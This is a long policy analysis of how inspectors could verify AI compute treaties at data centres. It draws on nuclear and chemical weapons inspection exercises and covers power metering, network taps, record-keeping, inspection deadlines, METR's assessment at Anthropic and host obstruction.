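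In September the United States and China announced a regular dialogue that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two sides will "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Such a channel might help clear up a misunderstanding, but the quoted statements give neither country a right to inspect anything.

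### Has anyone tried an inspection?

A brief search found no trial inspection, tabletop exercise or verification pilot at an AI data centre in 2025 or 2026, though it could easily have missed a small or unpublicised one. About 60 arms control professionals, researchers and students met for two days at the Uppsala event in April 2026, but they analysed data on old treaties rather than rehearsing an inspection.

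In 2024 Wasil and colleagues suggested an exercise that researchers could hold without access to a data centre. One team would think of ways to hide a training run or a facility, a second would devise ways to detect it, and the first would then try to evade those methods. Such an exercise could expose a weak rule cheaply, but it could not show how long it takes to find one particular chip among 10,000 or whether a host's engineers would let an outside inspector near the racks.

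## Which lessons about access carry over to compute facilities?

When British hosts let practice inspectors into a nuclear weapons store, they could cover the nuclear weapons and still let the team look for chemical ones. At a compute facility, the chips that hold a company's most valuable model may also be the ones that carried out a forbidden training run, so a host cannot simply cover the chips it wants to protect and show inspectors the rest. The older methods for controlling what visitors see in a building transfer well, but those that require inspectors to recognise a forbidden object on sight do not.

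### What a host has to protect

A model's weights are probably the host's most valuable secret, but a visitor can't memorise or photograph them. Algorithms, the methods that make training cheaper or models better, are much easier to reveal. An engineer might disclose one in a sentence, or an expert might guess one from how the host has wired its chips. Hosts must also protect their customers' data, which belongs to people with no part in the dispute, and their security layouts, which could later help a burglar or hacker.

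Some of the information that inspectors would need for compute accounting is secret. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which describes how Claude's developer, Anthropic, works with outside assessors, gives "compute or training information" as an example of commercially sensitive material.

A device that an inspector connects to the network may be riskier than a walk-through. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 gigabits a second as a typical speed for a link at the edge of a data centre. At that speed a device could copy a one-terabyte model in 80 seconds. It could also plant software that keeps copying after the inspectors leave. Taking inspectors' phones and reading their notepads, as the Norwegian hosts did, would not prevent this. The host would have to examine the device as closely as Britain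 and Norway examined their information barrier. If the host supplied the device instead, the inspectors would worry that it had been rigged to mislead them.

Secrets can also leak from the inspectors' own offices. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and probed its systems in May but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An inspectorate that held data from several rival countries would be a more tempting target.

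### Fallback positions and covers

The practice of preparing fallback positions carries over almost unchanged. Cooper advised hosts to decide beforehand what they needed to hide, and to start with a restrictive offer and relax it in steps. If inspectors asked about a rack, the host could first read out the chips' identifiers while the inspectors watched, then let them read the identifiers themselves. Next it could let them clamp a power meter around the supply cable, and finally it could send records of the rack's work to a neutral cluster for checking. None of these steps would show the inspectors any model weights. The host would have to prepare the later steps well in advance, because engineers cannot safely improvise a new data connection during an inspection.

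Shrouding needs stricter limits at compute facilities. Hosts could still cover screens, customers' names, wiring diagrams and guard rooms. But the British rule that a cover may hide only objects too small to matter would allow little else, since three servers can hold more chips than the 2025 draft treaty would allow without monitoring. It would be better to check the cables. A chip needs electricity to compute and a fast connection to join a large training run, so inspectors could accept a cover once they had confirmed that no power or data cable ran beneath it. The cover might still hide unplugged chips that the host could use after the inspectors left, so the host would have to lift it for a full count.

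The host can avoid some of these arguments by keeping unrelated secrets elsewhere. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible.

### Opening 20 racks out of 1,000

Suppose a hall has 1,000 racks and inspectors open 20 at random. If 100 of the racks were used for a forbidden run, the sampling formula from the British component building gives about an 88% chance that the team opens at least one of them. If only five were used, the chance is about 10%, and the team would have to open about 345 racks to raise it to 88%.

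Five racks could be enough to break a strict limit. If each rack held 32 H100 chips, the 100 racks would reach the draft treaty's ban threshold of 10²⁴ operations in about a week, while five would take about five months. A host willing to wait could therefore use fewer racks, which would make inspectors much less likely to open one of them.

The inspectors' chance of catching the host is lower than even this 10%, which is only the chance of opening a rack that took part. A chemical shell in a bunker is evidence of a violation if the inspector recognises it, but a rack holds the same servers, fans and cables whether its chips have been training a forbidden model or answering users' questions. If nothing else distinguishes the two uses, the chance of detection is zero however many racks the team opens. The host could also stop the job before the inspectors opened the door, or move it to other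 racks without taking anything past the inspectors at the exits.

Choosing racks at random therefore carries over for checking hardware. Opening 20 racks can reveal missing chips, chips of the wrong type or an undeclared network cable. Random choice doesn't work for checking what the chips have done unless inspectors have an instrument or a record that distinguishes banned work from permitted work. If they could recognise a rack used for banned work half the time, their chance of catching the host would be about 64% with 100 such racks and 5% with five.

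### What the power supply shows

At the German ammunition depot, inspectors looked for secondary indicators such as protective suits and medical supplies. A training run needs neither, so inspectors of compute facilities would need different indicators. The most promising is electricity use. During training, thousands of chips calculate together, then pause to exchange results before the next step, so their power use rises and falls about once a second. Chips answering users' questions do not share this rhythm.

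In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) made 930 five-second recordings of the power drawn by a single Nvidia H200 chip. They could tell training from answering questions and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to their software. That may still be too inaccurate to support an accusation. If 3% of chips not being used for training gave a reading that looked like training, a team that tested one such chip in each of 20 racks would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm.

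A host can also disguise the work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used readings that chips already produce about themselves to detect training, and 59 of its 93 training jobs were disguised as something else. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, put the accuracy of this approach at 98.2% overall, but 43% to 87% for the hardest disguised jobs. The host also controls the hardware that produces these readings.

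Kimpson and colleagues wanted a method that didn't depend on the host's hardware, so they simulated a meter on the power supply of a whole facility. The power rhythm of a real training run drifts because every step waits for the slowest chip, so a search for one fixed frequency soon loses it. They therefore adapted a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a signal as its frequency changes. When the host was not trying to hide its training, the method detected at least 96% of runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate and only two meter readings a second.

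They then tried eight ways to hide the rhythm. The only one that worked well was to vary widely how much work the chips did in each step. Its strongest form hid training in 73% of the five-minute recordings, but a full day of monitoring still caught 87% of the runs. In a small test on a real chip, a host using this disguise also needed 93% more computation to train a model to the same standard.

These results are promising, but the facility was simulated because measurements from real ones are proprietary. The forbidden run also used 90% of the facility's AI power. A run on five racks out of 1,000 would use about 0.5%, so inspectors would probably need meters on individual racks or rows to detect it. Harmless work, such as a large batch of tests on a model, can also have a regular rhythm. Inspectors could keep a list of each facility's harmless rhythms, but Kimpson and colleagues point out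 that a host who knew the list could adjust a training run to match one.

The signal may also weaken as AI changes. Models now use more computing power to answer questions, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that training and use may become harder to tell apart.

Cooling data is a poor substitute for a power meter. In the simulation, averaging the power over one second cut the detection rate to 32%, and the air and water in a cooling system take much longer than a second to change temperature. Cooling data can show roughly how heavily a facility is being used, but no one seems to have published a test of whether it can reveal training.

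### Records the host cannot rewrite

Business records are useful for checking a compute facility's building and chips, because electricity suppliers and chip sellers keep copies. They are much less useful for checking computing jobs, since the host may have the only record. For those, inspectors would need a record that builds up automatically and that the host cannot edit.

One way to get it is to watch the exits. For 13 years, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues recall, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left. A trained model leaves by cable, so Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that taps every data cable between the chips and the outside world. It works in three steps:

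1. The device overwrites unused parts of each data packet, where a host could hide a message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that the gaps between them carry no code.
2. It calculates a hash, which is a kind of cryptographic commitment to the contents. Inspectors receive only the hashes, and the host keeps the data.
3. Later, inspectors pick some of the hashes, and the host must send the matching data to a secure cluster for checking.

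This is a computational counterpart of an information barrier, but it avoids Britain and Norway's need for a processor that both sides trusted. A passive splitter, an optical part that runs no software, gives the host a copy of everything that goes to the inspectors, so each side can check the other's equipment without having to trust it.

Random checks work much better on records than on racks, because computers can check thousands of records. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing a host that had misreported 0.1% of its records, however many records there were. But a hidden training run might send out very little data until someone exported the finished model, so the share of false records could be far smaller than 0.1%.

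The tap also leaves a serious gap, because the same model can give slightly different answers to the same question, and a host could use those differences to smuggle out data. In the worst case, a facility with 200,000 chips could leak a one-terabyte model this way in under three days. A host might also send signals by radio or along the power lines, so inspectors would still have to search the building for other ways to send data out. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated part of the system in software but have not built the device. They expect a demonstration to take a small team a few months.

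Taps inside the facility could show more of what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and others, proposes recording random samples of the data that enters and leaves the chips and comparing them with the code the host has declared. Tapping each chip's own connections would be very difficult. The links between servers are easier to tap but reveal less.

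### Seals on machines that keep breaking

Chain of custody carries over to the taps, meters and chips, but ordinary maintenance makes it much harder to keep. Cankaya and colleagues estimate one unexpected hardware failure for every 50,000 hours of a chip's work, based on a training run by Meta. In a hall of 1,000 racks with 32 chips each, that is about 15 failures a day. Technicians would have to open sealed racks to fix many of them, and could swap a part during any repair. At Jülich, one mishandled container ruined the inspectors' conclusion. A compute inspectorate would need a routine for recording repairs and a limit on how many gaps in custody it would tolerate.

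Hashes give better custody of data than glitter seals gave of a warhead, because they reveal any change immediately, without anyone comparing photographs. But they prove only that the data hasn't changed since the device recorded it. If the host fed in false data from the start, inspectors would have an unaltered record of that false data, much as they might have followed a dummy bomb through dismantlement in Norway.

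### Repeating the work or proving it

Once inspectors have a reliable record of a declared job, a trusted cluster could repeat part of it and compare the results. The main technical obstacle is rounding. Chips may add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the last digits, so an honest repeat may not match exactly. If inspectors allow for small differences, a cheat can hide information in those differences. Cankaya and colleagues report that exact repeats are already possible when the hardware, software and grouping of requests stay the same. The Chinese company DeepSeek has released software that does this for one of its large models. The two sides would still need a cluster that they both trust.

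A host might instead prove mathematically what its computers did. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, which lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove that this model produced a given answer. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help to verify limits on the pace of AI development. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the prototype has an overhead of 70 to 95 times. Proving one answer in a hundred would therefore add roughly 70% to 95% to the cost of running the model. Inspectors would also learn nothing from the proofs about chips that were doing something else.

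Scher and Thiergart describe another option, a secure processor attached to each AI chip that would compare the contents of its memory with the declared job. A protective case would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In 2024 they thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years, but in April 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described the wider project as still at an early design stage.

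| Method | What inspectors could learn | State of development, 2025–26 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power metering | Whether a large training run is probably under way | Tests on single chips, simulation of a facility | No test at a real data centre |
| Cooling data | Roughly how hard the facility is working | No known test for detecting training | Too slow to show the rhythm of training |
| Taps on outside cables | Whether the host's records match its traffic | Design and partial software simulation | Data hidden in a model's answers |
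| Repeating declared jobs | Whether a job gave the stated result | Exact repeats possible under fixed conditions | No cluster that both sides trust |
| Mathematical proof | Which model produced an answer | Working prototype | Very high cost, and no view of undeclared work |

None of these would let an inspection team arriving in December 2026 establish what a large facility had been computing. Power metering is probably the closest to being usable, because a meter can clamp onto a cable without accessing the host's data. Its readings could give inspectors a reason to look more closely, but not enough evidence to accuse anyone.

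### METR's access to Anthropic

No state has let foreign inspectors examine its AI developers, but Anthropic has voluntarily given outsiders a close look. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessors spent eleven weeks inside the company, put in the work of roughly 2.5 full-time employees and interviewed its staff about 15 times. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR as saying that they saw internal data on training compute, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future model.

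METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by a speedup as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Readers cannot check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public and removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

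The arrangement resembles the trial at the West German chemical plant, where inspectors could read the production figures but could not include them in their report. It differs from an information barrier, which hides the secret from the inspectors too. METR's staff saw the evidence, and everyone else has to trust their judgement. A government that suspected a rival of cheating might not accept that unless some of the inspectors were its own people, but then the host would be showing its secrets to the country it most wanted to keep them from.

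AI companies seem to have withheld more when the material was more sensitive. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR said that, with exceptions noted in the report, nothing important to its conclusions had been redacted. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing. It began to redact heavily when METR examined how the company develops its models, which is closer to what a compute inspector would want to know.

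METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, which would have been a simple form of compute accounting. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check partway through. Unlike a host under the chemical treaty, Anthropic had no duty to try to settle the question another way, and METR could only tell its readers what had happened.

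METR was also less independent of its host than a treaty inspectorate should be. It took no payment, but it noted that companies could deny it access in future if it criticised redactions. One team member had been discussing a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect AI inspectors to be people the industry would like to hire, so an inspectorate would need rules for such conflicts of interest.

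The assessment was not meant to test a challenge inspection. Nobody had accused Anthropic of anything, the company had agreed to the visit, and the published accounts do not mention a search of a data centre. Mowshowitz praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation but wanted Congress to demand the full report, by subpoena if necessary. A national government can compel a company on its own territory to hand over such a report, but an international inspector would have only the rights the host government had agreed to.

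## Which lessons about timing carry over to compute facilities?

A host can use the wait before an inspection to destroy evidence, so a deadline works only if the evidence survives the wait. The chemical and test-ban treaties mostly meet this condition, because many of the traces their inspectors rely on last for weeks or longer. A compute facility's building and chips last too, but evidence of what the chips were computing can disappear in minutes. Even the 24-hour deadline in the 2025 draft treaty would be too late to save that evidence.

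### Traces of explosions and poisons

The share of a radioactive gas that remains after t days depends on its half-life, T:

Share remaining = 2^(−t/T)

Xenon-133 has a half-life of about 5.25 days, and argon-37 has one of 35 days. The table applies the formula to the test-ban treaty's deadlines and the Jordan exercise.

| Days after the explosion | Stage of the inspection | Xenon-133 left | Argon-37 left |
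|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Deadline for arrival, if the request comes on day 0 | 45% | 89% |
| 10 | Inspectors reached the host country in Jordan | 27% | 82% |
| 35 | Laboratory in Jordan had found xenon under the quarry | 1% | 50% |
| 130 | Roughly the end of the longest permitted inspection | Almost none | 8% |

During a six-day wait, about half of the xenon-133 decays but only a tenth of the argon-37. Aalseth, Day and colleagues (2010), in *Measurement of 37Ar to support technology for On-site Inspection*, judged that argon-37 lasts long enough for inspectors to finish before decay limits what their instruments can detect. According to *Development of a low-level Ar-37 calibration standard* (2016), the gas should remain detectable for months.

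Evidence that lasts can still be ambiguous. Argon-37 may come from nuclear reactors as well as nuclear tests, and *Will 37Ar emissions from light water power reactors become an obstacle* (2020) notes that nobody monitors the reactor releases. But a host cannot make either gas decay faster, so negotiators can work out in advance what fraction will remain after a given delay.

Chemical traces are less predictable, though some last a long time. *Fatal sarin poisoning in Syria 2013* describes a woman who died within a day of her suspected exposure on 29 April 2013. Investigators took tissue samples several weeks after her death, which reached the OPCW's laboratory in July. Laboratories in Germany and the Netherlands then analysed them to verify the poisoning. According to *Commentary on: a review on delayed toxic effects of sulfur mustard* (Shadboorestan, 2012), mustard gas can stay stable for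 more than a week in mild weather, and some forms can last up to ten years in soil.

Chemists can also look for an agent's breakdown products. *Benzyl trichloroacetimidates as derivatizing agents for phosphonic acids related to nerve agents* explains that a breakdown product may be the most abundant trace of the nerve agent soman. The OPCW tests laboratories on their ability to identify such products.

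These examples come from a body and from battlefields, so they do not show how long traces survive in a plant whose staff have five days to scrub it. They suggest that the longest wait the chemical treaty allows is short compared with how long many traces last if left alone. The main danger during that wait is that staff will deliberately clean the traces away.

### How quickly a host can erase a computation

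Most of the physical evidence at a compute facility would survive a ten-day delay. A host could not hide a large building or its connection to the power grid in that time, and would struggle to remove thousands of chips unseen. Chip sellers and electricity suppliers keep their own records. Staff also remember what they worked on, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that large AI projects tend to involve hundreds of people. A host could coach them before inspectors arrive, but it could not easily be sure that all of them would lie.

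The computation itself is much easier to get rid of. The host can stop a job at any time, and a chip's working memory loses its contents when the power goes off. Staff can also delete the facility's logs and any saved copies of the model. They can copy the model elsewhere first, which can take under two minutes.

OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November 2026, describes a system that halts a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. OpenAI built the system for safety, and stopping a job does not erase its logs, but a 24-hour notice period is about 2,500 times as long as the company needs to stop one. The system also tracks model workloads across OpenAI's research computers, the kind of record that inspectors would want someone other than OpenAI to hold.

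### A suspected run on day 0

Suppose a declared facility has 10,000 H100 chips. On day 0, a rival government suspects that the host has just begun a training run that will exceed the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations. Using every chip, the run would take 2.3 days. Nobody has installed independent monitors, but officials watch the exits from day 0.

The table compares three waiting times. The chemical treaty allows up to five days between telling the host which site inspectors want to see and letting them in. The draft AI treaty would allow 24 hours. In the Jordan scenario, inspectors arrived about ten days after the explosion.

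| What inspectors want to know | After 24 hours | After 5 days | After 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the building run 10,000 chips? | Yes, from its power and cooling | Same | Same |
| Are the declared chips there? | Yes, by counting | Yes, if the watch on the exits was reliable | Same |
| Was the facility busy on day 0? | Roughly, from the electricity supplier's records | Same | Same |
| Is the suspected run under way? | Only if the host has left it running | It may already have finished | Same |
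| What did the chips compute on day 0? | Only from the host's own logs and files | Same | Same |
| What do the staff know? | Interviews, with little time for coaching | Interviews, with more time for coaching | Same |

If inspectors enter after 24 hours instead of ten days, the host will find it harder to move chips or coach staff, but the inspectors will learn little more about the computation. After 24 hours, the host would have completed about 43% of the run. It could save its progress, stop the job, and resume after the inspectors left.

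Monitoring a site's exits matters more when the deadline is short. If Anyone Builds It's *Article X*, the version of the draft that replaces consensus with a majority vote, improves on the chemical treaty's exit monitoring. Officials may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles leaving it throughout the 24 hours, whereas the chemical treaty requires no record of departures for the first day. But searching vehicles would not stop a host from sending out a model by cable. The 24 hours also begin only when the inspectorate calls for the inspection, after a vote that has no deadline in the article. If the accused has a seat on the council, it will know about the request before the 24 hours begin.

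A short deadline is more useful at a secret facility. The draft treaty bans groups of more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites, so inspectors could prove a violation by finding the chips, without knowing what they had computed. At eight chips per server, 10,000 chips fill 1,250 servers, and the host would find it much harder to remove them in 24 hours than in ten days. Treaty drafters can therefore make some rules easier to check by banning something that lasts, such as an undeclared stock of chips, as well as the computation.

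### Securing records in advance

At a declared facility, the records have to be beyond the host's control before anyone asks for an inspection. The network taps proposed by Cankaya and colleagues would do this by giving the inspectorate a hash of everything that enters or leaves. If the host later deleted the data behind a hash, it could not produce the matching record, so inspectors would not mistake the deletion for an empty log, though they might never learn what was deleted.

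Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a year of records from 100,000 chips would take up at most about 1,260 petabytes. The disks to store them would cost roughly €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

Negotiators would also have to decide how long the host must keep the records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that, to protect people's privacy, a storage period of perhaps days might be enough, especially when checks find no discrepancies. Inspectors who arrived on day 10 could then find that the host had lawfully deleted the records from day 0. The storage period has to cover the time it takes to form a suspicion as well as the treaty's delays, and intelligence about a secret training run could take months to emerge. The paper also suggests that inspectors choose hashes at random, without seeing the contents, and that the host keep only the matching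 data. That would support routine checks, but inspectors could no longer go back and examine a particular day in full.

#### Snapshots on the chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that AI chips save occasional snapshots of a model's weights for inspectors to examine later. Large models do not fit on one chip, so each chip would save only its share of the weights. The snapshots have to be frequent enough to catch the shortest forbidden training run, but each one can slow training because other chips may have to wait while one chip saves its data.

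With 100,000 H100s, a run could reach the draft treaty's limit in 5.6 hours. If every chip saved a snapshot at midnight, the host could fit the whole run between two midnights. If each chip saved once a day at a random time, about 23% of the chips would have a snapshot from the run, and inspectors who checked 20 chips would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one such snapshot. But on random schedules, more than one chip would start saving every second, so training might rarely run at full speed. Inspectors would also need to know that the host had not replaced the software that takes the snapshots.

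#### Sealed meters

Monitoring a chip's power use takes time to set up, because the software must first be trained on recordings of permitted work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a coil around a chip's supply cable to record 23.4 hours of current. Software trained only on permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the recorded intervals of forbidden training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five different ways. When the recordings of permitted work left out idle periods, the software flagged 99.97% of idle time.

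Inspectors would notice so many alarms, but corrupted recordings may be more dangerous, because a host that slipped forbidden work into them could presumably train the software to accept it. Inspectors should therefore supervise the recordings before any dispute begins, when they have time to check each job.

Power records also need support from other evidence. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements on Nvidia A100 chips in which power records alone could, in the worst case, fail to rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure fell to 5.9% in the most restricted case when inspectors could repeat the declared work under known conditions, which requires saved records of that work. At a facility with 10,000 H100s, even 5.9% would be enough to reach the draft treaty's limit in 20 to 40 days, depending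 on how efficiently the chips worked.

#### Resident inspectors

Scher and colleagues would rely on resident inspectors at first. They could check a broken seal within minutes and watch technicians replace a faulty server. Because a server looks the same whatever it computes, the inspectors would be most useful for protecting the meters and taps. Sealed devices with regular visits might be enough at some facilities. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests copying nuclear inspectors, who read their devices' logs on site under the owner's supervision.

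### Objections to permanent monitoring

The cost of continuous inspection is a serious objection for small facilities but a weak one for large ones. Keeping three inspectors on duty around the clock would take about 13 people working 40-hour weeks. At the $130,000 that senior nuclear and chemical inspectors earn, they would cost about $1.7 million a year. If each cost $500,000, as much as an AI engineer, the total would be $6.5 million. Ten thousand H100s cost about $310 million at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, so the team would cost about 0.5% to 2% of the price of the chips each year. At a site with 16 chips, the same team would cost several times what the chips are worth, so governments would have to move chips into fewer facilities or accept lighter monitoring at the small ones.

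The security risk is harder to quantify. Stored prompts could include medical records or classified information, and some AI companies let customers opt out of data retention. Cankaya and colleagues point out that even hashes could reveal something if each covered only a few words, because an inspectorate could hash likely phrases until it found a match. The remedy is to hash longer stretches of data. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification under their draft would still risk leaking sensitive information.

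Governments may also find a permanent presence harder to accept than occasional visits, because it affects every honest host every day, while many states might never face a challenge inspection. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may prevent verification before technical limits do. Harack and colleagues see the conflict between transparency and security as the central political difficulty for some AI agreements.

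Permanent monitoring does not depend on one government accusing another. If governments proved as reluctant to request AI inspections as they have been to request chemical weapons inspections, a system that secured evidence only after a request might never secure any. Sealed meters and taps with scheduled visits would probably be easier to negotiate than resident inspectors and would preserve most of the same evidence.

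None of these measures helps at a facility that inspectors do not know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that reviews of training code and data can cover only monitored chips, while a cheat might use a small secret data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates, from a single analysis, that outsiders could detect a hidden facility with the power of 10,000 H100s. They may also find smaller ones, but the analysis does not establish how small. Negotiators therefore need both advance records for declared facilities and a short deadline for undeclared ones.

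### How long an inspection takes and what it interrupts

Inspectors in Jordan needed five weeks because they had to search 1,000 square kilometres. Inspectors at a compute facility would already know which building to search, and could probably check the hardware within the chemical treaty's 84 hours. Checking the random sample of 100 chips suggested by Baker's method would take a pair of inspectors about 17 hours if they needed ten minutes to find and identify each chip. Several pairs could finish in a day and spend the rest of the 84 hours looking for undeclared rooms and cables.

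Good preparation would shorten the visit. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which covers chips the United States allows companies to export, proposes that the operator submit its documents beforehand. Inspectors would then compare serial numbers with the declared list and photograph the equipment, recording the time and place. They would also check the identities of the company's representatives. This precaution follows a case in which a defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection.

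Repeating the host's computations takes much longer. To repeat 1% of a month's work by 10,000 chips, a trusted cluster of 100 similar chips would also need a month. Finishing in 84 hours would take more than 850 chips. The time also depends on how much traffic each hash covers. If one hash covered a whole month's traffic, inspectors would have to repeat the whole month's work to check it. Hashes do not decay as xenon does, so inspectors can leave the site before this work is finished.

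The operator's main cost is idle chips. Suppose each H100 costs $31,000 and lasts four years. Stopping 10,000 of them costs about $8,900 an hour, or $750,000 for 84 hours, before counting staff, buildings and lost sales. Stopping only 100 chips for an hour costs about $90 if they are working independently of the others. If they are part of one large training run, the other 9,900 may have to sit idle too, which would raise the cost to $8,900.

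Operators already cope with frequent interruptions. Cankaya and colleagues base their estimate of hardware failures on a Meta training run that used 16,384 chips and stopped unexpectedly about once every three hours. Inspectors could limit the disruption by choosing chips at random and waiting for the run to save its progress before the host stops those chips. They should not reveal their choice until the progress is saved, because the host could use the wait to swap the chips.

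Repeated inspections could disrupt a facility far more than a single one. *Article X* would allow 20 challenge inspections a year in each country but sets no limit on how long each may last. If all 20 targeted one facility and each stopped it for 84 hours, its chips would be idle for 70 days. A government could use repeated inspections to slow a rival's AI industry without finding any violation. A treaty could reduce this risk by limiting how many chip-hours inspectors may interrupt at each facility, and by letting them read meters and collect records while the rest of the chips keep working.

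## What do the exercises teach about a host that obstructs?

An honest operator has good reasons to resist an inspection that idles its chips or exposes its customers' data, and a cheating operator can give the same reasons. A refusal is therefore weak evidence of cheating, unless the host had already agreed to allow what it now refuses. In the exercises, inspectors practised working around reluctant hosts and recording what the hosts withheld. But no exercise reproduced the pressure that UN inspectors faced in Iraq in 1991, when soldiers kept them in a car park for four days.

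### How hosts obstructed in the exercises

Hosts used six main kinds of obstruction, and an honest host might have used any of them.

| Kind of obstruction | Instance from an exercise | Possible innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | D.I.R.E., the fictional host in the Washington scenario, kept inspectors outside for the full 108 hours | Staff need time to put away unrelated secrets |
| Dispute over the perimeter | D.I.R.E. proposed a larger perimeter that took in a railway, a highway and a river | A faxed map may not show which side of a road the line follows |
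| Safety or secrecy objection | British hosts limited Norwegian inspectors to 75 minutes, citing explosives and radiation rules | The rules may be real |
| Refusing a question as irrelevant | A German escort would not discuss the depot's guards | The answer could help a thief |
| Restricting equipment | Maridia held up the inspectors' geoprobes in Jordan | Heavy machines may need permits |
| Outright refusal | D.I.R.E. would not let inspectors sample drums of apparent waste | The contents may reveal a trade secret |

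The experts at Tucker's workshop saw two ways a host could obstruct an inspection by enlarging the perimeter, even though this seems to offer inspectors more than they asked for. It keeps inspectors further from sensitive buildings while they watch the exits. It also gives the host more places to put objects it has taken out of the suspect building, so inspectors without precise intelligence have more ground to search. Because further argument would have delayed the team, the OPCW's headquarters accepted D.I.R.E.'s enlarged perimeter within an hour, asking only to move the line to the other bank of the river.

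The Chemical Weapons Convention limits how long this argument over the perimeter can last. The two sides have 72 hours to agree once inspectors reach the perimeter the host proposed. Even if the host takes the full 36 hours to bring them there, the 72 hours run out at the 108-hour deadline for entry, so arguing cannot delay entry past that deadline.

### What inspectors could do about it

Inspectors could not force their way in, so they had to persuade the host to give them access. The simplest way was to keep negotiating. A host following Cooper's advice would have fallback positions ready, so its first refusal might not be final. Inspectors can ask what the host is willing to show them instead, and remind it that the chemical treaty obliges it to look for an alternative.

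Inspectors also have some bargaining power. The workshop's experts thought a host could use a method of managed access only if the inspection team agreed to it, so the team can decline a method that would show too little. The host would also like the inspection report to describe it as cooperative. But if the team declines and the host does not improve its offer, the team may see nothing.

Inspectors can then record the refusal. Workshop participants expected a note-taker to accompany the team leader and every sub-team that dealt with the host. If inspectors found something ambiguous, they could ask the host's staff to photograph it with an instant film camera and make a copy for each side. The OPCW had excluded digital cameras because their images were too easy to alter.

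The treaty requires inspectors to report how far the host's cooperation allowed them to carry out their task. They must submit a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning to their office and show the host a draft of the final report within 20 days of the inspection. The host may propose changes, but it cannot delete the account of a refusal merely because it dislikes what the inspectors wrote. A useful account would give the exact request, the host's reason for refusing and any alternative it offered, because governments need those details to tell a reasonable objection from an excuse.

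The last remedy is to refer the matter to a political body, such as the OPCW's Executive Council. ElBaradei argued in the UNIDIR collection that a host's reluctance to cooperate warns states of possible cheating early enough for them to begin responding. But a host can make that warning less clear by accusing the inspectors of asking for too much. Tucker's experts expected inspections to be inconclusive mainly because of disagreements over access or mandates too vague to settle the original suspicion.

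### The car park in Baghdad

Inspectors in Iraq had far stronger rights than inspectors under any treaty, because the UN Security Council had imposed the inspections after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, but Iraq still obstructed them. According to a White House chronology, Iraqi personnel fired warning shots in June 1991 to keep inspectors away from some vehicles. The Security Council condemned Iraq's conduct on 23, 25 and 26 June and sent a high-level mission to Baghdad. By 5 July, Iraq had promised the UN immediate access to sites and the right to stop moving vehicles.

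The promise lasted about two months. On 6 September Iraq blocked the first team that planned to use helicopters, according to the United Nations' *Chronology of Main Events*. Later that month inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found many documents about Iraq's efforts to acquire nuclear weapons. Iraqi officials confiscated some of them, and the inspectors reported items missing when they got the papers back.

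On Tuesday 24 September the 44-member team arrived unannounced at another records office. This time the inspectors refused to give up what they found, which included personnel files identifying the nuclear programme's key scientists. Iraq would not let them leave with the papers. The Christian Science Monitor's *UN Inspection Team Hails Compromise From Iraqi Leadership* reports that the inspectors loaded the documents into their cars and slept on them so nobody could take them.

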